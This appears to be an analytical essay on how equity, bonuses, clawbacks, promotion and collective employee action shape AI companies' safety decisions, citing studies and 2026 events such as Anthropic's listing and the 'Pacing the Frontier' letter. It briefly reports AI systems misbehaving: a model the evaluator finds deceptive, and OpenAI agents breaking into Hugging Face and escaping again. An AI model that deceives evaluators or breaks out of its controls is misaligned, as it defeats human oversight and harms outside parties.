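An executive who profits from a launch may sincerely find a safety evaluator's transcripts less alarming than the evaluator does. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, published in 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of participants read the same file about a lawsuit and try to settle it. Each participant also guessed what a judge had awarded, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. When participants learned their side before reading the file, plaintiffs guessed much higher awards than defendants, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap shrank by more than half, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The bias seems to have come mostly from how participants took in the evidence. An evaluator could try asking an executive what a set of results would mean before revealing that they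 come from the company's own model.

A small bias can change a decision. In the example where a moral appeal doubles *G*, the executive delays because $10 million is more than $8 million. If he persuades himself that *p* is 0.7% rather than 1%, the $10 million falls to $7 million and he launches.

*The Impact of Executives' Gender, Financial Incentives, and Shareholder Pressure* (Theis and Nipper, 2021) studied 123 American executives and managers, a group more like the decision-makers at an AI company. Participants imagined sitting on the management board of a manufacturer that was building a $100 million factory. Each divided 30 cents per share between the next dividend and better social and ecological standards at the factory. Participants could earn up to $3 by choosing the dividend, and the researchers donated the money allocated to standards to charities.

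On average, participants put about 19 of the 30 cents into standards. Those whose real pay depended more on financial goals put in less, though the evidence for this pattern isn't very strong (p = 0.064 on a two-sided test). Among men, each extra percentage point of pay tied to financial goals was associated with putting in 0.06 cents less, so a man with 70% of his pay tied to them would put in about 3 cents less than a man with 20%. The estimate for women was about twice as large, but that difference could be due to chance. Telling participants that the company's shareholders were dissatisfied made no clear difference.

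Everyone in the experiment stood to lose the same amount from a delay, and no choice could affect anybody's real bonus, so personal loss can't explain this result. Theis and Nipper think people brought habits encouraged by their real pay into the experiment. They acknowledge that more altruistic people may instead choose jobs where less of the pay depends on financial performance. They measured pay schemes rather than assigning them, so they can't tell which explanation is right. This matters to a board because changing an executive's bonus would help only if the bonus had shaped his habits.

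Participants' empathy and attitudes to sustainability didn't clearly predict how much they spent, although attitudes to sustainability did in an earlier trial with members of the public. Theis and Nipper suggest that pay may override character among executives, but 123 people are too few to rule out that character has a modest influence.

In *The gift that keeps on giving*, Boland, Ewelt-Knauer and Schneider (2021) assigned participants to schemes that differed in charitable giving but not in pay. In each of ten rounds, 99 students each divided 100 points between a safe option and a gamble that paid either 2.5 times the stake or nothing, with an average return of 0.83 points for every point risked. Every participant kept 10% of the payoff, and in three of the four groups a charity also received money.

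| Where the donation came from | Average points gambled, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No donation | 47.23 |
| The company's overall profit | 48.71 |
| The participant's own project | 36.25 |
| The participant's own project, for a charity she had chosen | 42.04 |

Students gambled less when the charity's money depended on their own project, probably because they felt responsible for it. For an AI company, this suggests giving one named executive responsibility for a launch instead of spreading it over a committee. Letting students choose the charity seemed to undo almost half of this reduction, but this could be chance (p = 0.09). Boland and colleagues suspect, but did not measure, that students who had picked a cause overrated its odds because they wanted it to win.

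If they are right, an executive may be biased by money he doesn't plan to spend on himself. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge makes greed a less likely motive, but a founder who hopes to pay for malaria vaccines has a moral reason to want a high share price. He may find this bias harder to notice than a wish to be rich. Applying results from students gambling for a few dollars to the founders of an AI company is a large extrapolation, though.

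### When a penalty weakens a moral motive

The classic study of crowding out is *A Fine Is a Price*, published in 2000 by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently, parents had thought of lateness as an imposition on the teachers, and the fine led them to treat it as a service they could buy.

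A clawback could have a similar effect on an executive, who might come to see a dangerous launch as a risk he has paid for. The executive with *G* = $1 billion, a 2% share and no clawback delays (10 > 8). If the board adds a $100 million clawback and this lowers *G* to $600 million, he launches, because 1% of the combined $700 million is $7 million, which is less than $8 million. A clawback of $800 million would have made him delay even after the same fall in *G*. Similarly, parents would surely have arrived on time if the fine had been 1,000 shekels. The main danger is penalties large enough to change how people think about a decision but too small to deter them.

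Research on why people obey the law gives this idea only indirect support. *Autonomy over authority* (Tovmasyan, Onitiu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who followed the law because of their own values consistently intended to comply. Expecting consequences was sometimes linked to greater compliance and sometimes not. This suggests that penalties secure compliance less reliably than values do, but not that they weaken those values.

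Rules can also discourage employees by forbidding what they think is right. Acting morally tends to make employees more motivated and more willing to take initiative. In *Moral or Lawful?*, Kundro, Croitoru and Helgason (2024) argue that this benefit reverses when a law stands in the way of what an employee considers moral, and that the damage is smaller when she sees the law as necessary. They tested this in a field study at a company in a heavily regulated industry and in two experiments whose plans they registered before collecting data.

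Kundro and colleagues studied legal constraints on employees, not executive pay, but an evaluator may well face such a constraint. For example, a confidentiality agreement might forbid her from warning a hospital about the model when she believes she should. If the researchers are right, she may also volunteer fewer warnings inside the company. An executive might prevent some of this decline by explaining why secrecy is needed, for instance because the transcripts would help attackers.

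No published experiment appears to have varied AI executives' pay and compared how they respond to guilt, a chance to do good, and test evidence. Which appeal remains most effective when executives have a lot of equity is therefore a guess. Motivated reasoning would probably weaken the effect of test evidence most, because executives can find reasons to doubt it. Crowding out, where financial incentives displace moral motives, would weaken moral appeals most. If the only problem is that delay would cost executives a lot of money, either kind of appeal could work, but it would have to be stronger.

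### Equity as a reason for caution

Shares can also make an executive more careful, because their value may fall if his product causes a disaster. Let *L* be the company's loss in value if the harm occurs. He now delays when

p × (G + K + sL) > s × C

An executive with no conscience and no clawback (*G* = *K* = 0) delays when *pL* > *C*, whatever his share. If *p* = 1% and *C* = $400 million, he delays only if *L* is more than $40 billion. Anthropic's offer price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion in November 2026, counting all potential shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A serious scandal could plausibly cost it $40 billion, which is less than 3% of that valuation. By contrast, a manager who gets a cash bonus for launching on time may keep it whatever happens afterwards.

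This is a good argument for equity over launch bonuses, and the evaluator can use it when she speaks to an executive with many shares. It is much weaker for catastrophes because, as with the business case, the company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance of a disaster that destroys the $1.5 trillion company. The expected loss to shareholders is $150 million, which is less than the $400 million cost of the delay, so they would prefer to launch no matter how much everyone else could lose.

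Shareholders also lose money only if people trace the harm to the company, and an executive can escape the loss by selling first. Some executives won't sell because they don't see the danger. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found no evidence that banks did better in the financial crisis that began in 2007 when their chief executives' interests were closely aligned with those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives hadn't sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they lost very large sums. Having so much to lose evidently didn't make them cautious enough. Perhaps they were biased, or their shareholders had wanted them to take the risks.

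### OpenAI's exit agreements

William Saunders, a safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2024. Like many departing employees, he signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, so that he could keep the right to sell his equity. He told TIME that by giving an interview he might lose access to vested (already earned) equity worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team that April, refused to sign and believed he was giving up millions.

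After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said that it would not take back equity from employees who criticised it, and Sam Altman said that it never had. But a threat can deter employees even if it is never carried out. A former employee with $3 million of equity who thinks that speaking to a journalist carries a 5% chance of losing it faces an expected cost of $150,000.

The agreements penalized people for describing a danger, whereas a safety clawback would penalize those who caused it. The agreements didn't stop current employees from warning their managers, but they probably weakened such warnings, because an executive who ignored one had less reason to fear that the employee would later resign and talk about it.

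Saunders gave his interview anyway, and Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement, so the threat didn't silence everyone. Outsiders can't count the people who signed and kept quiet, or tell which of them had anything to report.

### Jacob Coxon's unvested equity

Leaving a company before equity vests can make a warning more credible. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This answers the common suspicion that researchers who call AI dangerous are advertising how powerful their employer's models are.

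Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had done anything wrong. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about the future. He also still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. It's hard to know whether a warning about Anthropic would make OpenAI's shares more valuable or frighten investors away from both companies.

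His shares would have vested in about November, the month Anthropic went public. Few people would give up that much money by leaving two months early. An employee in his position could reasonably decide to stay quiet until the vesting date, even if the company launches a model in the meantime. Mills points out that other AI researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably vested. A company that wants early warnings could let equity vest a little every month from the start, so that no single date makes falling out with a manager so expensive.

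### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company priced them at $83, and they opened at $111.50 before closing at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The seven co-founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion at the $83 offering price.

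Employees can now see how their company's share price moves after a decision. Suppose an employee has $5 million in shares and the price falls 5% after a model is postponed. She loses $250,000 on paper that afternoon, and the colleagues she is asking to support the delay may lose similar amounts. It would be hard to tell whether the delay caused the fall, since the shares lost about 13% between the opening and the close on their first day, but employees may blame the delay anyway.

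The listing can also make employees more independent. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, The Tech Portal reports. The employee with $5 million could take out $500,000 before tax, enough to pay her rent for some time if she loses her job. This would remove some of the personal insecurity that Widder and colleagues found among technology workers. Once her remaining shares are free to trade, she also won't need the company's permission to sell them, unlike OpenAI's departing staff, who did.

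Most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days before they can sell the rest. Co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company have to wait up to 365 days. Equity should make people most careful during these lock-ups, because they would lose money in a disaster and couldn't sell first. But they also gain from anything that keeps the price up until the lock-up ends, including putting off bad news. An evaluator who finds a serious fault shortly before that date should expect some colleagues to want her to report it afterwards.

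Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's executives to force a launch. The co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its management must weigh shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to *Anthropic-IPO*, an article on the German site finanzen.net. An Anthropic executive who tells an evaluator that shareholders won't allow a delay would be exaggerating their power.

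The company's bills would give him a better excuse. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of sales at the rate of its third-quarter revenue, $16.96 billion. The company held $131.8 billion at the end of September, easily enough to pay the $69.8 billion due within 12 months, so it can afford two weeks of testing. But it has committed to buying computing power for a much larger business than it has now, and executives who need such rapid growth will resist a policy that makes long delays routine.

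A stock market listing also gives the evaluator some legal help. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Releasing a dangerous model isn't in itself a securities offence, but an evaluator might have a case to report if the company told investors that the model had passed its security checks when it knew otherwise. The reward therefore encourages warnings about misleading statements more than warnings about danger.

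### Who gets promoted

Safety staff complain that AI companies celebrate the people who build models more than those who urge caution. Two former OpenAI researchers have said something close to this. According to TIME, Jan Leike said when he quit in May 2024 that the company's safety culture had taken a "backseat" to product releases, and Saunders made a similar complaint about "the next new shiny product".

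Companies can praise the people who build products more than the people who evaluate their safety, without meaning to discourage anyone. A launch has a date and a team to congratulate, and a promotion committee can look up how many customers it won. An evaluator who may have prevented an accident has nothing comparable to show, because nobody knows whether it would have happened. Burris's research on employees who challenge existing practices suggests that her manager may also rate her lower for objecting.

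Promotion can change a company's response to warnings without changing anyone's mind. If a hypothetical company starts with equal numbers of cautious and bold managers, and promotes the cautious ones half as often at each of three levels, it will have eight bold executives for every cautious one at the top. The bold executives may sincerely believe in launching quickly and honestly say that bonuses haven't influenced them, but an evaluator who raises a safety concern will still find few allies among the executives.

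Builders deserve much of their praise, since a company that celebrated only caution would build no models. But it would be better to reward accurate warnings than to reward every warning, which would encourage employees to raise too many. A company could check its testers' hunches against later events and promote evaluators on that record, just as it promotes a research lead for a good model. If the problems to which a tester assigns a 30% chance occur about 30% of the time, her warnings about them are useful, even though most turn out to be false.

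### Paying executives for safety

A board could address the cost of delay more directly by tying part of executives' pay to safety. Companies in other hazardous industries have done so, and at least one of these schemes became notorious. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its proxy statement the next year, the company called 2010 its best year for safety performance, and its executives received bonuses partly on that basis. Transocean had measured the rate and potential severity of accidents across all its operations, and those figures were good. After public criticism, it apologised for the wording, and senior executives donated their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

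An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If it pays executives for having few safety incidents, counting the evaluator's deceptive model as an incident could reduce the research lead's bonus. That gives him a new reason to classify the behavior in her transcripts as a quirk.

In 2024, Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security, after hackers working for foreign states had broken into its systems and a US government review board had called its security culture inadequate. From that July, a third of the individual-performance part of their cash bonuses depended on a board committee's assessment of their cybersecurity work. A committee's judgment is harder to manipulate than an accident rate, though it can be too lenient. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the change made Microsoft safer. Attackers exploited serious flaws in its SharePoint software in July 2025, but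 the company might have had more such flaws without the change.

Safety bonuses are also small compared with equity. If the executive in the first row of the table stood to lose a $1 million safety bonus when harm occurred, his expected cost of launching would rise by only $10,000, while the delay would still cost him $8 million. A bonus might influence him more by showing what the board cares about than through the money itself.

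For safety warnings to compete with the pull of equity, a board would have to put executives' shares at risk. American stock exchanges already require listed companies to recover executives' incentive pay when it was based on financial results that turn out to be wrong. The rule doesn't cover dangerous launches, but a board could write its own. It could hold back a large part of each executive's shares for five years and cancel those shares if an independent panel found that the executive had launched a model despite a serious, unresolved warning. This would be fairer than waiting for harm, since whether a launch causes harm depends partly on luck.

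Such a rule would give executives a reason to avoid written warnings, so the panel would have to treat refusing to read the evaluator's memo as seriously as deciding to ignore it. Listed companies must publish how they pay their top executives, so Anthropic's employees will be able to check whether safety affects that pay.

The evaluator can't change anyone's contract in the two weeks before a launch, but she can ask that someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date judge her transcripts first. She can also ask that person to write down an estimate of the danger before the executives discuss what a delay would cost.

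## Open letters, resignations and collective pressure

The evaluator and her colleagues can make it riskier for an executive to ignore them, though they can't change what a delay costs him through his shares. Suppose she shows her colleagues the transcripts, and 40 of them sign a letter asking for two more weeks of testing. The letter contains nothing about the model that wasn't in her memo, but the executive now knows how many of his staff agree with her. He can't easily punish them all, and he has to consider how many might leave.

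### What numbers add to a warning

Forty signatures are weaker evidence about the model than they look, though they are much better evidence about the staff. If all the signers read the same few dozen transcripts, any mistake in those transcripts would mislead them all, and the executive would learn more about the model from one colleague who independently repeated the tests.

Open letters also show employees that colleagues share their concerns. An evaluator may not know that the engineer at the next desk has the same worry, and each may keep quiet because the other does. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later left, as saying that a 2026 letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody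 else does too. Once employees know that others share their concerns, a second letter can be easier to organise than the first.

Signing together also spreads the risk of retaliation. The 45 employees who documented retaliation after the 2018 Google walkout were roughly 0.2% of participants, though others may have experienced it without documenting it. This average is less reassuring for the organisers, because managers can easily identify them.

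The threat to leave can be put as a sum. If *n* people would each resign with probability *q* when the company ignores them, and replacing one costs *R*, then granting a delay that costs *C* saves the company money when

n × q × R > C

Fortune (2024) reported pay packages of up to $10 million for experienced AI researchers. If *R* is $10 million and *C* is the $20 million delay from the earlier example, the delay is worthwhile when ten of the 40 would cost that much to replace and each has more than a 20% chance of leaving. The executive may still refuse, because giving way invites more threats and people don't always leave when they say they will.

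### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called "exit", or try to change it, which he called "voice". His "voice" includes public protest, so it is broader than employee voice in organisational research. Loyal people will stay and argue for longer. Voice has more force when people can leave, since managers can safely ignore a complaint from someone who has nowhere else to go. But if leaving is very easy, people may not bother to complain.

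*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) uses bargaining power to explain why AI researchers had won several disputes with their employers. In the definition Belfield borrows, a side has bargaining power if it can make a failure to agree hurt the other side while remaining bearable for itself. AI researchers had plenty of this power because they were hard to replace and could find similar pay elsewhere. They also had a strong shared culture, partly because they went to the same conferences. Their position was weakened because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

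Belfield expected this power to weaken if universities trained researchers faster than companies wanted to hire them, or if a larger workforce had less in common. This power might now also weaken because a company that can hand much of an engineer's work to a model loses less when she resigns. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Evaluators may keep their leverage longer than programmers, because someone still has to decide what to test and whether to believe the results. But an employee who saves her influence for a more important decision may have less of it by then.

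The most powerful threat of mass resignation at an AI company so far helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023. It had nothing to do with caution, so it gives no assurance that staff who are hard to replace will use the same power to promote safety, especially when a delay would reduce the value of their shares.

### Project Maven

In March 2018, the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, in which the US Department of Defense used AI to analyse drone footage. The next month, 3,000 employees signed an open letter asking Google to cancel the project and to adopt a policy of never building technology for warfare. In June, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the Maven contract, and published a set of AI principles. In October, it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large military cloud-computing contract.

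Only around 3.5% of the about 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent company had signed. The signers had some advantages over an evaluator who wants to stop a launch. Their request was specific, the contract was small for a company of Google's size, and Google could grant the request by letting the contract expire.

The employees got less than they had asked for. The principles ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work, and Google removed the weapons pledge in 2025. Project Maven also continued, and by 2026 it was using a model made by Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. When Anthropic refused to allow its AI in fully autonomous weapons, the department cancelled its contract and eventually reached an agreement with OpenAI. Staff at one company can change what that company does, but a customer can take the work to a rival, which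 is a good reason for employees to organise across companies.

Abdalla (2025) argues in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* that such victories have become rarer since then, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they can't end under pressure from workers. The paper counts 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in American newspapers, but this can't confirm the claim because the count doesn't record how often the workers won.

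### "Right to Warn"

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about employees' freedom to describe dangers. They asked AI companies for four things:

- no more agreements that forbid criticism of the company;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and outside experts;
- a culture of open criticism;
- no retaliation against someone who goes public after the other channels have failed.

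Several current OpenAI employees signed an open letter anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*. OpenAI's spokeswoman agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to the company's existing hotline. Google declined to comment.

OpenAI had given up its non-disparagement agreements the month before, after Vox reported on them, so journalists probably deserve more credit for that than the letter does. OpenAI's written policy and California's SB 53 later met parts of the second and fourth demands. The letter may have helped, but by then many other people were asking for the same things.

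Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences. He called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation", TIME reported. His worry is reasonable because an executive who expects evaluators to talk to journalists may share less with them. But keeping confidences protects the public only if the company acts on what its evaluators tell it in private, and the signatories had lost faith that this would happen. Two years later, Achiam himself signed a letter, which did not reveal any secrets or accuse any company.

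### The July letter

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that progress deliberately.

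The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 had signed anonymously. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names even though such senior people had given theirs. Some may have feared their managers, and others may just not have wanted attention from strangers.

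In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi roughly estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed the open letter by that evening, using LinkedIn profiles to count employees. OpenAI's share was about the same as the share of Google's staff who had opposed Project Maven.

The letter's signatories asked for preparation for a slowdown that might never be necessary, though some press coverage described it as a call to slow down. As thezvi points out, this let people sign whether or not they thought the time had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained that the wording played down the danger, with phrases like "emerging risks" that could mean today's security problems or human extinction. Both are probably right. A blunter letter would have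 had fewer signatures, but an executive who reads this one can't tell how many of the 1,134 signatories would support an immediate pause.

The letter is also hard to describe as pressure on executives, because so many of them signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. The signatories made their request to the government, so the companies did not have to do anything that day. Still, employees can cite their company's endorsement later if an executive claims that only outsiders worry about the speed of AI development.

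### September: a resignation and its effects

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reproduces the thread. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but thought they had to build such AI first because nobody else would behave responsibly. He ended by asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions.

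Coxon found Anthropic's safety work sincere, but had come to think that without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

Coxon's colleagues had heard most of what he said before. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar statements within days. Six people told The New York Times that some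 workers were also urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

On 10 September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She asked people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage by staying. People who sign open letters usually have no organisation to check what happens next, and the coalition could help with that. An opinion article in IPS Journal compared AI workers with Hollywood's writers and actors, who won rules on studios' use of AI through strikes and collective bargaining. Unlike those writers and actors, AI researchers mostly have no unions and no agreements that bind many employers at once.

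At a company-wide meeting the same week, Altman told staff that OpenAI could slow its development, perhaps together with other companies, though some might not agree, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published his essay calling on developers to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed with it.

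### November: calls to stop training

By late November, some employees wanted much more than preparation. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported on 24 November that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models internal, or whether to train new ones at all. Multiple employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers who knew the possible consequences of releasing models that were still internal feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

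OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic's reply is more useful to employees because it describes a delay that has already happened and acknowledges that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. But the demand was to stop training, and Anthropic's example was only of delaying it.

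Mills's anonymous sources presumably included more worried employees than contented ones. The report shows that the dispute exists at both companies, but not how many employees are on each side.

### Whether employees moved the leaders

The leaders' decisions seem to weaken the case that employees pushed them into calling for a slowdown, even though the letter, the resignation and the appeals came before the leaders' statements.

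| 2026 | What the company or its leader did | Type | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–29 July | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter | Statement | The letter, and news of the Hugging Face attack |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Decision | The attack, and Astra's test results |
| Week of 7 September | Altman said OpenAI was open to slowing down | Statement | A warning by Pachocki, and possibly Coxon's resignation |
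| 12 September | Amodei called for a slower pace; Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators | Statement and promise | Coxon's resignation and staff appeals |
| September | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days | Decision | Another escape by its agents |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Decision | Poor results on safety tests |
| By 24 November | Anthropic delayed pre-training of a model | Decision | Unknown; Anthropic cites security |

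The statements tended to follow collective action by employees, while the decisions with a known cause followed an incident or a test result. Employees still had some influence on those decisions because they ran the tests, but they seem to have had it more as evaluators and investigators than as signatories.

Even the statements could have other causes. Altman called the July attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and Coxon said that such incidents had increased his fears. If the attack frightened employees and executives independently, they would have begun to say similar things at about the same time without either group persuading the other.

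The leaders had also said much of this already. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter, and Altman was discussing the need for pacing with White House officials by July. So they didn't come to these views in September, though something may have hurried them. OpenAI's view in July was that the world might need to slow AI development at some point, and six weeks later Altman was telling staff that the company was open to slowing down itself. Pachocki had recently written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies shared safety standards, and Altman expressed almost the same hope at the meeting. Pachocki may have persuaded Altman, but he is the company's chief scientist and could reach him without a petition.

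Members of Congress from both parties added to the pressure by calling for investigations after the September warnings, which Representative Ro Khanna described as a wake-up call. Political pressure is only partly a separate explanation from employee pressure, because the politicians were reacting to employees. Staff who can't persuade an executive directly may still persuade a senator whom the executive has to answer.

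Commercial interest is harder to interpret because it gave the companies reasons both to support a joint slowdown and to avoid one. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has a good reason to sound careful when a former researcher has just accused it of gambling with people's lives, in comments that drew more than 150 million views. A joint slowdown would also let the leading companies keep their positions while spending less. But they feared that an agreement among themselves would break antitrust law and that Chinese developers would catch up. These fears probably explain why leaders were more willing to praise a joint slowdown than to start one.

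Musk's response is weak evidence against the staff-pressure explanation. According to thezvi, his company was the one conspicuously missing from the July letter, yet he endorsed Amodei's essay as quickly as Altman did. Leaders apparently don't need pressure from their own staff to agree that everyone should slow down.

Dated drafts of the essay would help distinguish between these explanations. If Amodei was already writing it in August, Coxon can't have prompted it, though he may have affected when it was published. Notes from executives' meetings would show whether they discussed resignations or only the attack. It would also help to know whether anyone had estimated for them how many researchers might leave. Outsiders rarely see such records, but a lawsuit can make them public, as Musk's suit against OpenAI did with Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman.

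Comparing companies gives only limited evidence of whether staff pressure works. Anthropic had about five times Google's share of signatories, so if staff pressure matters, Anthropic should have slowed down more. But Anthropic also has founders who worry about AI and attracts staff who do, so it might have slowed down more even without a letter. It would be much better evidence if a company reversed a decision right after a staff letter, with no new incident, test result or hearing in between. Google's decision on Project Maven comes fairly close, and closer than anything on the public record of 2026, although the press was also criticising the contract.

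On this evidence, employees probably got their leaders to speak sooner and more urgently. There is little sign so far that letters or resignations have stopped a training run or a launch.

### The cost of resigning

One objection to resigning in protest is that it removes the people best placed to warn. Hirschman saw the same problem in organisations generally, because the people who care most about a decline in quality are often the first to leave. Suppose a launch review has ten members, four of whom would object to a reckless launch. If three of the four resign and each replacement has a one in ten chance of being someone who would object, the expected number of objectors falls from 4 to 1.3. The next launch then meets less resistance, and the executives may honestly report that their experts agree.

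Researchers worried about safety may be gathering at the company they trust most. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 to do much the same job at Anthropic, and Coxon made the same move in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Anthropic's share of signatories in July was three times OpenAI's. If this continues, these researchers will have the least influence at the companies they worry about most. Losing talent gives those companies a reason to improve, but it also leaves them without the people who would have told them how to do it.

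The objection is weaker in Coxon's case than it sounds. He trained models and didn't test them for danger, so Anthropic lost someone who made its models more capable. He conceded that his departure wouldn't slow the race by itself, according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. His departure mainly affected people who stayed. Hubinger and others said in public what they had been saying in private, and they kept their access to the models and the executives.

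Employees who stay also achieve nothing if leaders ignore their concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo left the following April and helped to organise the "Right to Warn" letter. OpenAI lost his forecasts, but if his account is right, it hadn't been acting on them. Employees who speak out while staying also take a risk, although OpenAI denies that it dismissed three safety researchers in October for raising concerns.

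An evaluator who is deciding whether to resign should ask what her last few warnings changed. If one of them led to an extra test or a narrower release, she would lose some influence by leaving. She would lose much less if executives thanked her each time and launched on schedule. She can also decide in advance what would make her leave, such as a launch without the planned two weeks of testing, and tell the research lead privately. Telling him before she resigns gives him a chance to prevent it.

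Resigning the week before the launch would get attention, but it would also leave the research lead as the main person interpreting her transcripts. If she does resign, she should first file her report through a channel that reaches the board and make sure that a colleague who is staying can run the tests again.
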